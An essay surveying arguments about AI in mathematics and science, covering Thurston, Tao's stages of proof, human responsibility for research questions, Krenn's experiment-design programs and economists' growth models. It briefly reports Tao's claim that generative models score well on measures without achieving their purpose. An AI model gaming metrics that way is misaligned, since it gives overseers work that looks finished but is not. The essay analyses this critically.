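Some people hold that mathematics and science exist so that human beings can understand the world and decide what to do in it. Unlike Zahavy's view, theirs could still be right if a machine came up with a theory as new as general relativity. They don't claim that machines are bad at research, and several of them deliberately assume that machines are good at it.

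### Thurston and the point of a proof

The classic statement of this view is *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), by William Thurston, an American geometer who had won the Fields Medal. Thurston thought the right starting question was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, not how they prove theorems. People who are new to computers, he wrote, often print out something like the first 10,000 primes and then find that they have no use for the list, because they wanted to understand primes. He thought the quarrel over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to know why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about Appel and Haken's result.

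Thurston drew on his own work as a young man on foliations, which divide a space into layers, a little like the pages of a closed book. He proved major theorems quickly and published them in the usual dense style. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and students stopped taking it up. He thought the field still had plenty of interesting questions, and concluded that his papers had been too hard to learn from and had left other people little credit to earn.

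Thurston behaved differently with his next subject, three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured, roughly, that one can cut any such space into pieces, each with one of eight standard geometries, and proved this for a large class of spaces. He then spent years explaining the background, sent notes to about 1,200 people, and was slow to publish proofs of all his results. Others found their own proofs, and the field grew. When Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture in 2003, he used a quite different method, as Thurston had thought likely.

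The foliations episode is a useful precedent because mathematicians left the field while Thurston was proving theorems faster than anyone else could absorb them. But it is a single case, the account is his own, and he changed several things at once when he moved to the second subject. He also had a reputation to defend. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had recently used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example of insight without a fully published proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget this context. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn answered that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's power should be careful about generalising from what satisfied him. They were probably right, since a reader with weaker intuition may need every detail on paper.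 But their objection is about how people come to understand mathematics, and it doesn't challenge Thurston's claim that understanding is the aim.

### Tao's five stages

Tao wrote his 2026 essay for mathematicians, who may soon be in the position the foliation specialists were in, with proofs arriving faster than anyone can absorb them. He asks readers to assume that AI will be good at research mathematics, and he compares the present with the period from about 1900 to 1930, when paradoxes about sets forced mathematicians to spell out what they took for granted about proof. He thinks they now have to spell out their goals, and his partial list includes solving problems, developing theories, understanding the world, training young mathematicians, sustaining a community and making things of lasting beauty.

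These goals used to go together. Someone who solved a hard problem often invented a technique to do it, which other people then learned, taught and put into textbooks. So mathematicians could count solved problems and trust that the other goals would be met too. Tao expects this to break down because of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If a hospital ranks surgeons by how many of their patients survive, for instance, the surgeons may start refusing the sickest ones. In mathematics, a company trying to solve as many problems as possible may be able to do so without producing a technique that anyone learns.

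Tao gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to have this effect. Generative models are designed to produce output that looks satisfactory, so they are good at scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure. AI companies also profit from achievements they can advertise. The first reason is weaker when a computer checks the proof, because a proof that passes is valid. Even then, having a proof doesn't guarantee the other things on Tao's list.

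He then asks what mathematicians want from one goal, solving problems. His first answer is more solutions, but he keeps finding ways this could go wrong and adds a stage each time.

| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong if the work stops there |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A person or a machine produces a proof | The proof may be wrong |
| Verification | Referees or a computer check it | Nobody may understand it |
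| Exposition | Someone explains the argument clearly | Other mathematicians may ignore it |
| Acceptance | Others absorb the result and use it in their own work | The result may stay in its first, awkward form |
| Canonicalisation | The field settles how to state, prove and teach it | |

Tao expects AI to get much better at exposition, but he thinks a proof can be too polished. If the routine steps and the hard ones read equally smoothly, readers can't tell where to slow down. He recalls filling the margins of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and says he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

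Euler's bridge argument is an example of canonicalisation. Euler didn't fully prove that a suitable walk exists whenever the numbers of bridges allow one. Carl Hierholzer proved this more than a century later, and students now learn his result and Euler's as one short theorem about graphs.

Tao thinks canonicalisation is the most valuable stage and the one least open to optimisation by AI. It is the slowest stage, and it needs broad agreement among mathematicians, which no author or tool can produce alone. This argument treats finding a better formulation and getting people to adopt it as one task, though machines might do one better than the other. An AI system could draft twenty treatments of a theorem overnight and test which of them gives the shortest proofs of later results. Mathematicians would still decide whether to adopt any of them. Tao's argument is convincing about adoption, but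 it gives much less reason to think that machines will stay bad at finding formulations.

Some evidence on this came in early 2026, when the company Math Inc used AI to turn Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on sphere packing into a formal proof. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) describes the result as a 200,000-line block that nobody would want to merge into Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, because it offers no general definitions or lemmas for others to build on. Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, puts the best models' ability to canonicalise at barely above zero, but expects machines to overtake people at it eventually.

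If mathematicians can generate proofs faster but the later stages don't speed up, proofs will pile up at each of those stages. Tao wants mathematicians to give less prestige to whoever proves a result first and more to those who explain, referee and rework it. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Max Weinreich (2026), who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, doubts that this would leave mathematicians much of a role. He says that people come to understand an argument by writing it up themselves, and that checking a flood of machine-written papers sounds boring rather than prestigious. He points out that when Tao published an explanation of an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, Tao disclosed that it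 reported thoughts he had obtained from AI. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The example suggests that exposition won't keep mathematicians busy for long, but it doesn't refute Tao's claim about purpose, since people who read the explanation may well have understood the counterexample better.

### Who decides that a theorem matters

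In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), Mark Braverman, a theoretical computer scientist at Princeton, argues that revising what counts as valuable is part of a mathematician's job, even if it looks like moving the goalposts to start praising explanation just as machines learn to prove theorems. He compares this to appraisers marking down gold after someone discovers how to make it cheaply, which nobody would call cheating. True theorems are all equally true, he points out, and most have no direct practical use, so one matters more than another because people value it more. For a long time mathematicians could avoid discussing this, because a result that solved a notoriously hard problem seemed important without further argument. Now that machines can solve such problems, mathematicians have to say which questions they care about, and a machine can't settle that for them.

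*A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts the view of progress as working through a checklist of major problems with the view that progress is open-ended. The checklist is a fairly recent human choice.

Braverman is right that changing what one rewards isn't cheating. But if mathematicians always came to value whatever machines couldn't yet do, the limits of machines would in effect determine their values, which he doesn't want either. One check is whether anyone valued understanding before it was convenient. Thurston did, decades before AI could prove anything of interest to him. Bessis, who admits that the appeal to understanding sounds like an all-too-convenient excuse, also cites René Descartes, who complained in 1628 that the ancient Greeks had published their results and hidden their method. But the record is mixed. The English mathematician G. H. Hardy dismissed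 exposition as work for second-rate minds, and Bessis says the best jobs went to those who proved the hardest theorems.

Bessis explains why a profession that cared about understanding would reward theorems. His reputation rests on solving a well-known conjecture, but he thinks the definitions that made the solution possible are the better work. Definitions are hard to judge, but a solved conjecture is easy to recognise. People found big conjectures so difficult that anyone who solved one had almost certainly come up with a new concept, so the theorem was good evidence of the concept. It stops being good evidence once machines can prove theorems in other ways. Bessis's account gives the mechanism behind Tao's point about Goodhart's law, and it resembles Collas's description of theorems as a residue.

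Tao wants to redistribute credit. Bessis thinks mathematicians must also tell the public that they have been giving it the wrong idea of their subject. Seven months before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, he warned that they would look like sore losers if they waited until an AI company had announced a proof.

### Responsibility for the question

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) concerns both control over research and understanding of its results. A working group of sixteen, convened by Jim Portegies, wrote it after a conference in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The group worries that as technology companies get more involved, mathematicians will choose questions because AI can handle them, rather than because experts think they are deep. Universities short of money may find company partnerships hard to refuse,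 which would add to the pressure. The group wants mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, accept delays where a tool conflicts with their values, and keep sole responsibility for the correctness of what they publish, but it doesn't ask for a ban.

In October, the computer scientist Hoda Heidari and the philosopher Aydin Mohseni proposed two conditions for delegating research tasks to AI in any science (*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, 2026). They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so that their argument would still hold as models improve. The first condition is that the scientific community can still explain and contest the results, and keeps the skills to do so. The second is that accountable people keep deciding which questions matter and what the answers mean for human ends.

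Heidari and Mohseni want each question a team pursues to have a named researcher who answers for it, can give reasons for it, and has real authority to reject an AI system's proposals. They ask for a name because nobody can observe whether a person really chose a hypothesis that a machine had ranked first, but colleagues can ask that person to defend the choice, as they already do in job talks and grant panels.

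Heidari and Mohseni argue that people should choose research goals even if an AI knew their values well enough to choose for them. They compare this to an election. Even if a machine could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from the voting. They concede that scientists and funders now choose most research questions with little input from the people affected. This weakens the comparison, since a machine that consulted the public could be more democratic than the present system, but they answer that the lack of input is a reason to consult the public more.

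### Krenn's quantum experiments

Physicists already have experimental designs that work before anyone can explain them. Mario Krenn and his colleagues wrote a program called Melvin to design experiments that put photons, the particles of light, into complicated quantum states. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes how they gave the program a target state and rules for what each piece of laboratory equipment does to light. Melvin then searched through combinations of equipment and saved useful groups of parts for reuse. Its designs were often asymmetric and hard to understand. Scientific American reported that the team could need days or even weeks to understand one, though other laboratories successfully built some of the experiments.

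A more extreme case comes from gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers to measure tiny distortions of space. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used AI to produce more than fifty designs that should outperform the planned next generation. One sent the light around an extra ring three kilometres long. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari said he would have called the design ridiculous if his students had brought it to him. After months of work, his team realised that it probably used an idea for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

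This looks like Tao's problem in another science, but Krenn drew a partial remedy from the philosopher Henk de Regt. De Regt holds, roughly, that scientists understand something when they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes how this idea led to a new program, Theseus, whose designs physicists can usually understand at once.

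Theseus represents an experiment as a drawing. Each dot is the path of a photon to a detector, and each line is a pair of photons that could arrive at the two dots it joins. In a simple version, each line is labelled 0 or 1 for a property that both photons share. Physicists keep only the runs in which every detector registers one photon, so they look for sets of lines that touch every dot exactly once. Suppose a drawing has four dots. Lines labelled 0 join A to B and C to D, and lines labelled 1 join A to C and B to D. Only the two 0 lines together, or the two 1 lines together, touch every dot exactly once, so the four photons must all have the value 0 or all have the value 1. If nothing in the experiment reveals which pairs they came from, the photons are entangled, meaning that describing each one separately can't capture the state of all four.

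A physicist can also see that two possible lines, from A to D and from B to C, are unused, and that adding them with the label 2 would allow a third value. This is the kind of step de Regt had in mind, because it requires no calculation. Theseus also deletes the lines a design doesn't need. According to *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (2020), this reveals the core of the solution, which physicists can then generalise.

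Krenn's experience suggests that how hard machine results are to understand depends partly on how people set up the search. Before Theseus, *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) noted that designs made from distinct parts are often easier to interpret than those found by adjusting continuous settings. But Krenn and Champion would like a definition of understanding that a computer could measure and maximise, so that artificial scientists could have it too. They like de Regt's criterion because it doesn't depend on the scientist being human. If a machine met it, science's continuing need for understanding would no longer be a reason to need people.

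### Definitions, cures, money and deference

Defenders of human understanding can answer that the understanding has to be ours, but this may seem true only by definition. Thurston admitted that his claim sounded "almost circular". He suggested, half seriously, that mathematics is what mathematicians study and that mathematicians are the humans who advance human understanding of it. On that definition no machine can be a mathematician, whatever it proves, but the definition doesn't explain why it matters that the understanding is human.

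Heidari and Mohseni avoid the circular argument by calling human understanding one indispensable aim of science among others, and they give three reasons. People value understanding for its own sake, and they can correct failures in systems they understand. They also can't contest decisions they don't understand, so a society that has stopped understanding its science no longer governs itself.

The second reason gets weaker as machines get more reliable. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, observe that readers can repair a misplaced sign in a proof with a clear strategy, because they know what the step was meant to achieve. A formal proof that a computer has checked needs no such repair. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this reason would matter less if people could verify that AI systems shared their aims. The other two reasons express values.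 Someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can reject them without making a factual mistake, but wanting to solve as many problems as possible is also a value.

Heidari and Mohseni respond to the objection that patients want cures rather than explanations. They point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding it, and still use lithium, which they also don't fully understand. They would let a treatment that passes its trials go into use with the label "verified but not yet understood" while researchers work on the explanation. If the stakes are exceptional, they would let AI run the research without anyone following it, provided that the public or its representatives decide this democratically, the researchers disclose it, and explaining the results gets priority later. They admit that money spent on explaining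 cures that already work cannot be spent on finding new ones. Requiring a democratic decision could also be slow in an epidemic.

After these concessions, the requirement that people understand the results is rather modest in medicine and close to current practice. Bessis similarly thinks it would be rational to spend ten billion dollars of computing on the equations for a fusion reactor even if nobody understood the answer for a century or two, but he wouldn't say the same of the Riemann hypothesis. The requirement that people set the goals is less affected, because somebody still has to decide which disease to work on first.

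It is unclear whether anyone will pay for understanding alone. Weinreich asks how mathematicians could persuade politicians to fund them if research no longer required them, and Bessis expects mathematics to lose funding and students. A mathematician wrote in Boston Review that nine in ten of one department's proposals to the US National Science Foundation in a single year had the word "understand" in their abstracts. This shows that applicants promise understanding, but the grants also paid for theorems and training, so it doesn't show that funders would pay for understanding without them.

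Braverman answers that academic research mathematics in the United States involves only about 8,000 people, and that a society that leaves most thinking to machines will need many numerate people to stay in charge of them. This is a better argument for teaching mathematics widely than for funding research, unless good teaching depends on researchers. Tao argues that AI companies have a reason to pay because their models learn from theories that people have put into standard form, but that reason would disappear if machines learned to do this themselves. Understanding would still be as worthwhile, though all this may affect how many people can pursue it for a living.

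People could also keep the formal right to choose while leaving the choice to machines. Suppose an AI system ranks a hundred research questions every month, and the head of a laboratory approves the top one every time. The paperwork would look the same whether she had weighed them all and agreed or signed without reading. Heidari and Mohseni would ask her to give her reasons without the system's help, but she could simply learn the reasons it supplied with its ranking. If its rankings also turned out better than hers over the years, she would find it increasingly hard to justify saying no.

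It would help if she wrote down her own choice before looking at the ranking. Heidari and Mohseni recommend this order for interpreting results, because people who see a machine's reading first are drawn towards it. Outside supervised settings, they can offer it only as good practice, since nobody can check whether it was followed. Heidari disclosed that Anthropic's model Claude had identified four of the main objections their own paper answers, and had suggested the wording of its two-part test, which she adopted with minor changes. She can presumably defend every word of it, as the test requires, but that wouldn't tell a reader how much of the choice was hers.

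## The economists' view that human judgement becomes the scarce input

Heidari and Mohseni think people should keep choosing what to research. Several economists expect laboratories to pay people to do this, because choosing well becomes more valuable as machines make the related work cheaper. These economists start from the idea of complements, which are inputs whose value rises when another input becomes cheaper. For example, when digital cameras made photographs almost free, people took far more of them, and then wanted more storage and better ways to sort them.

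Agrawal and colleagues treat AI as a collection of prediction machines, which in a laboratory might predict which molecules will bind to a protein. Human judgement complements AI only as long as AI can't supply the judgement cheaply too. Suppose the laboratory can afford to test ten molecules a month. If its chemists can think of only ten, they test them all, and a colleague who is good at spotting promising candidates adds nothing. If a model proposes ten thousand, the results depend mostly on which ten they test, so her skill becomes very valuable. It loses that value if the model can choose the ten as well as she can.

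Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives radiologists as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, yet there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones's explanation is that reading scans is only part of the job, so a machine that reads them can make the rest of the work more valuable. (Doctors may also be ordering more scans.) He thinks automating three quarters of the tasks in a job can raise its pay but automating all of them lowers it, which he expects to happen to Uber drivers. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, likewise thinks bottlenecks could make automation benefit workers.

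### The four-stage model

Agrawal and colleagues apply this reasoning to science. Their definition of judgement, as weighing what matters both practically and normatively, takes in a feel for context, guesses about causes and an ease with analogies. Their equation for the growth of knowledge comes from the economist Paul Romer's work of 1990:

new ideas per year = ω × A × S

Here *A* is the stock of existing ideas, *S* is the number of scientists, and ω is their productivity. Dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate of ω × *S*, so if ω doubles, the same scientists make knowledge grow twice as fast. Agrawal and colleagues then split productivity into one number for each stage of a project:

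ω = α × β × γ × δ

The first, α, is the chance that a team comes up with a question in a given period. β measures how easily the team finds a workable idea among combinations of existing ones. γ is the chance that a design the team tests will succeed, and δ is the number of tests one scientist can run in the period.

Suppose that in a year a team has an even chance of finding a question and one chance in five of finding an idea for it, that one design in a hundred works, and that each scientist can run fifty tests. Multiplying these gives 0.05, or one success a year for every twenty scientists. An AI model that makes two designs in a hundred work, instead of one, doubles the output per scientist. (One consequence sits oddly with the idea that AI complements scientists. In this model, better designs and faster tests mean that a team needs fewer of them.)

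Judgement comes in mainly through β. To keep growth steady, Agrawal and colleagues assume that a team can consider only about 0.7 combinations for each existing idea, which for thirty ideas means 21 out of more than a billion. Something has to choose those 21 and then decide whether any are good enough to take further. Agrawal and colleagues think intuition probably matters most for choosing the combinations and deliberate reasoning for evaluating them.

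But none of the four symbols stands for judgement, and nothing in the equation requires a person to supply it. If a machine chose the 21 combinations better than a scientist, β would rise in the same way. Agrawal and colleagues explicitly assume that judgement will stay hard for AI for about ten years, and the continuing need for human judgement rests on that assumption rather than on the model.

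Agrawal and colleagues offer reasons for this view. The philosopher Michael Polanyi held that people know more than they can tell, which may explain why programs with hand-written rules fell short of Simon's hopes. But the economists concede that a neural network might learn this unspoken knowledge from examples. They also cite Polanyi's view that a scientist needs a personal obsession with a problem, and Einstein's report that he thought in images more than words. Einstein's report is evidence of how one person made discoveries, and there may be other ways.

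Their most testable example is a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet, which they regard as a typical case of abduction. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change and has to guess the rule. In early 2024 leading models solved at most 9 per cent of the puzzles, and by the end of the year OpenAI's o3 solved 87.5 per cent, nearly as many as people. On a harder set, introduced in 2025, the best systems went from a few per cent to 54 per cent by January 2026, against 60 per cent for an individual human. Agrawal and colleagues expected the gap to narrow further but to persist across the many areas where people have good judgement. They may be right about some of those areas, but their assumption has to hold for ten years, and AI systems improved greatly on their own example in two years.

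### Whether the stages multiply or take turns

Agrawal and colleagues also multiply the stages together to get output, and this choice matters as much as the assumption about judgement. It means that doubling the value for any one stage doubles the output, however low the other values are. If the stages instead happen one after another, and each takes a fixed amount of time, the gains from speeding up one stage shrink quickly because the others still take as long as before.

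If a laboratory's projects last a year, with three months in each of four stages, making one stage instant cuts a project to nine months. The laboratory then finishes a third more projects, and no further improvement to that stage can increase its output.

| What AI speeds up | Output if the stages multiply | Output if they take turns |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, twice as fast | 2 times | 1.14 times |
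| One stage, ten times as fast | 10 times | 1.29 times |
| One stage, instant | no limit | 1.33 times |
| Three stages, ten times as fast | 1,000 times | 3.08 times |
| Three stages, instant | no limit | 4 times |

Agrawal and colleagues write that clinical trials and other slow stages may mute the gains from AI for a long time. The right-hand column shows this effect, but their equation doesn't, because it multiplies the stages together. A slow stage then lowers output, but improvements elsewhere still have their full effect.

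Real research probably falls somewhere between the two columns, because improving one stage can reduce the work in another. A team needs about a hundred tests to find a successful design if one in a hundred succeeds, but only about ten if one in ten does. A model that improves the choice of designs this much saves most of the testing time, even if each test takes just as long.

### Weak links

Economists describe how stages combine with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how well more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. At 0, only the scarcest kind counts. At 1, the kinds combine as a product. Taking turns corresponds exactly to ½. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of costs, while everything else stays the same.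 Output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

When σ is ½, the exponent is 1. One of four equal stages has *s* = ¼, so the factor is 4/3, the same as in the laboratory above. The table applies the formula to larger parts of the economy.

| Work that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
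| All cognitive labour (a third of GDP) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of all work | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

In a much-quoted result from January 2026, Charles Jones calculated that infinitely productive cognitive labour would raise output by only 50 per cent. He calls the tasks that hold output back weak links, after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 by a brittle rubber seal although most of its other parts worked. By the time a journal published Jones's essay that summer, the figure was 19 per cent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The formula gives 19 per cent when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3 instead of 0.5.

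Both figures are small, but the last column of the table shows how much they depend on σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and cite another economist's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour. Those are estimates for industries or whole economies, and the stages of a research project could be easier or harder to substitute for one another. The formula also holds productivity in the other tasks fixed, but infinitely productive thinkers would presumably spend some of their time improving robots and laboratory equipment.

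Jones counts problem selection among the weak links. Computers invert matrices at enormous speed, he writes, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This fairly explains why a desktop computer with 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s hasn't made its owner 100 million times more productive. As a forecast about AI, it depends on the assumption, shared by Agrawal and colleagues, that machines won't make such decisions well.

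### Slow acceleration and explosive growth

The calculation above leaves out AI's effect on the discovery of new ideas, which could in turn improve AI. Jones and Tonetti include this feedback. They first looked at past data and found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers had at theirs. Most growth came from giving machines more tasks. If private businesses in the United States had automated nothing further after 1950, they would have lost at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth they achieved by 2023.

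Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when businesses automated each task, a step they call heroic. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their minimum for the gap between machines and workers in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They then ran the model forward. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would be with steady growth. (An earlier draft had 19 per cent.) Growth reaches just 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, because people still do some essential tasks and improve at them slowly. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so the model breaks down, but something dramatic would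 have happened first.

Many economists expect even less from AI than the slow case suggests. Daron Acemoglu, whom Agrawal and colleagues quote, estimated in 2024 that AI would add at most 0.9 per cent to GDP over ten years, but he deliberately left out any change to the process of science. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts to the importance economists place on weak links.

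In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues (2026) give more weight to feedback. In their model, progress in one field of research speeds up others, as when better software helps engineers design chips and better chips run more software. Bottlenecks slow this down, and ideas get harder to find, but growth can still explode if the feedback is strong enough. For example, if technology takes five years to double and each further doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, the doublings take 5, 4, 3.2 years and so on, and infinitely many fit into 25 years. If each doubling instead takes 10 per cent longer than the one before, growth keeps slowing.

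Jones and Tonetti have a similar threshold, so the two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. In the middle version of their model, machines gradually take over tasks, approaching but never reaching all of them, and growth explodes if a measure of feedback exceeds 1. That measure is 0.95 with figures for business as a whole and 2.06 with figures for computers. But when they assume that people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to half a per cent a year, the rate at which they assume workers improve. If σ is below 1, an essential task that only people can do limits growth however strong the feedback is. For science, then, the economists' disagreement is about whether judgement is such a task.

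### AlphaFold and the study that MIT disowned

AlphaFold is the standard case of AI accelerating one stage of research. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape in the laboratory could take months or years. Google DeepMind's program predicts it from the amino acid sequence, and its creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. As Agrawal and colleagues recount, Demis Hassabis has named three things that make a problem suitable for this approach: too many possibilities to search one by one, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data, real or simulated. Protein folding has all three, but choosing which protein to study lacks at least a clear measure of success.

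According to Agrawal and colleagues, a 2024 study by G. Cavalli found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret AlphaFold's predictions. This suggests that AlphaFold did not simply replace biologists, which fits the theory of complements better than Agrawal and colleagues' own equation, in which better designs reduce the size of the team. The finding only modestly supports the claim about judgement, because some of the checking is routine bench work that robots may take over.

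In materials science, predictions have outpaced testing. A system called GNoME assessed more than two million possible crystals and picked out 380,000 that it predicted would be stable. A laboratory that made and tested a thousand a year would need 380 years to finish. Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million simulations to look for materials that could capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics said the proposed materials had trouble binding the gas, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A team member replied that they had wanted to try out methods, not to identify materials conclusively.

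What looked like the best evidence on judgement also came from materials science. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He reported that a large American company had given an AI tool to its 1,018 materials scientists in random order, and that those who had it discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents. The tool supposedly took over 57 per cent of the work of generating ideas, so the scientists spent more time judging its suggestions. He also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output because they could tell which suggestions were promising, while the bottom third gained little. Prominent economists praised the paper, and many people cited it as evidence that AI turns scientists into judges of its ideas.

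MIT disowned the paper in May 2025. In a statement called *Assuring an accurate research record*, the university said that after an internal review it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", or in the research itself. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server and from the journal considering it. MIT did not publish the details of the review, citing student privacy. None of the paper's figures, including those on judgement, are reliable enough to use. Scientists may still be shifting towards evaluating AI's ideas, but the paper is not evidence of that shift.

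### Whether algorithms can take over the informal work

The economists Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) make the most direct challenge to Agrawal and colleagues. In *Science in the Age of Algorithms*, they compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric motors. They gained much more when they realised that machines no longer had to stand where a steam engine could drive them, and built new factories. Mullainathan and Rambachan expect AI to change how science is organised in the same way, and they don't assume that AI will match human experts.

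Mullainathan and Rambachan start from the gap between how scientists describe their work and how they do it. The official account covers the testing of theories but mostly leaves out where theories come from, which people treat as a matter of creativity, and how scientists decide which theory to use. The two economists think much of this informal work consists of looking for patterns in data and comparing them with theory, and that algorithms can do both. They have helped build programs that look for cases where a theory fails and that suggest new hypotheses from photographs of defendants.

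Their second target is the sense of what is "first-order", meaning important enough to include in a model. Economists have many theories of how people choose, and several contradict each other. An economist modelling health insurance must decide whether to include buyers' confusion, their private knowledge of their own health, or their weak self-control. If she also treated gym membership as a signal of good health, her audience would probably object that this isn't first-order, but few of them could explain exactly how they knew.

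Mullainathan and Rambachan want to turn economists' intuition about which theory to use into a prediction problem. Suppose economists applied five theories to 200 markets and recorded how well each one predicted what people did. A model could learn from the thousand scores which theories work in which kinds of market, and recommend one for a new market. It might sometimes recommend a theory that everyone knows to be false, because a simple, wrong theory can predict better than a more realistic one when researchers haven't measured many of the things that matter.

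The economists also ask why intuition about theories should be an exception, when algorithms already predict better than experts in many fields. One answer is that a court can record whether thousands of defendants turned up for trial, but researchers rarely record which theory worked where. They could start, although it would take years to build a good record, and in fields that change quickly the older data might not help much.

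Even a complete record would cover only part of what Agrawal and colleagues mean by judgement. A machine could learn from it which theories will predict well, which is a kind of research taste, but not how much liver damage to accept in exchange for a better drug. So Mullainathan and Rambachan make a good case against treating judgement as a single ability that only humans have, but they say little about its normative part.

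They write that even if algorithms became better at both prediction and interpretation, it might still make sense to divide the work, with people deciding what is worth measuring and algorithms finding patterns in the measurements. In one project they imagine, an algorithm finds an anomaly in shopping data, a person explains why it matters for consumers' welfare, and a formal model describes the mechanism. But they also suggest that algorithms could propose new things to measure. They illustrate how valuable such proposals can be with Gregor Mendel, who explained the traits of pea plants by hidden factors that nobody could yet observe. If algorithms learned to make suggestions of that kind, people would lose much of the role reserved for them.

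The economists don't think current AI systems can discover scientific theories yet. In their view, AlphaFold applies what scientists already know about proteins without adding to it, since nobody, as far as they know, has extracted a new theory of folding from the program. They also cite an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, including Rambachan and Mullainathan, in which a model predicted orbits without learning Newton's law of gravity.

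Agrawal and colleagues published a fairly friendly reply, *Abduction, Judgment, and Algorithms*, despite the difference between the two positions. They agree that the usual account of science leaves out the informal work, which they call abduction. They think it would be foolhardy to dismiss the idea that algorithms could do it, though they expect this would take further breakthroughs. They too cite the orbit experiment.

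Agrawal and colleagues mainly doubt whether the new arrangement would be desirable. Mullainathan has argued for AI as a "bicycle for the mind", which carries people further but leaves them to pedal and steer. Agrawal and colleagues wonder whether his plan is closer to a self-driving bicycle. Mullainathan and Rambachan suggest that theories need not stay in a form people can write down, because an algorithm could store what it has learned in a much more complicated form. The full theory would then exist only inside the machine, and scientists would understand only fragments of it. Agrawal and colleagues don't predict whether this would speed up science or slow it down. Their objection is closer to Thurston's concern for understanding, and it would still apply if the machine's judgement were excellent.

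### What limits science if thinking is cheap

Even if machines supplied good judgement at low cost, scientists would still have to wait for experiments. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of clinical trials, making everything else instant would still leave six years. Better judgement can raise the number of successful drugs without shortening the trials. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI could pick candidates well enough that only eight in ten failed, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs.

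The delay varies greatly between fields. Agrawal and colleagues point out that AI researchers can test many ideas simply by running code, while chemists have to make a substance before they can measure it. Time on telescopes and particle accelerators is limited, and a study of ageing in people takes decades whoever designs it. Validation also requires ruling out the possibility that a signal comes from a faulty instrument or from the way a model was trained, and Agrawal and colleagues expect specialists to keep doing this even in automated laboratories.

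Attention may be the tightest limit in fields where experiments are cheap. Agrawal and colleagues cite Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that researchers who adopted language models posted 36 to 60 per cent more papers on three preprint servers. Referees are mostly unpaid, and their number doesn't rise because authors write faster. Fluent prose used to be a rough sign that the author had taken care, but language models have made it a poor one. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on the author's reputation or university, which would hurt the outsiders these tools help to write.

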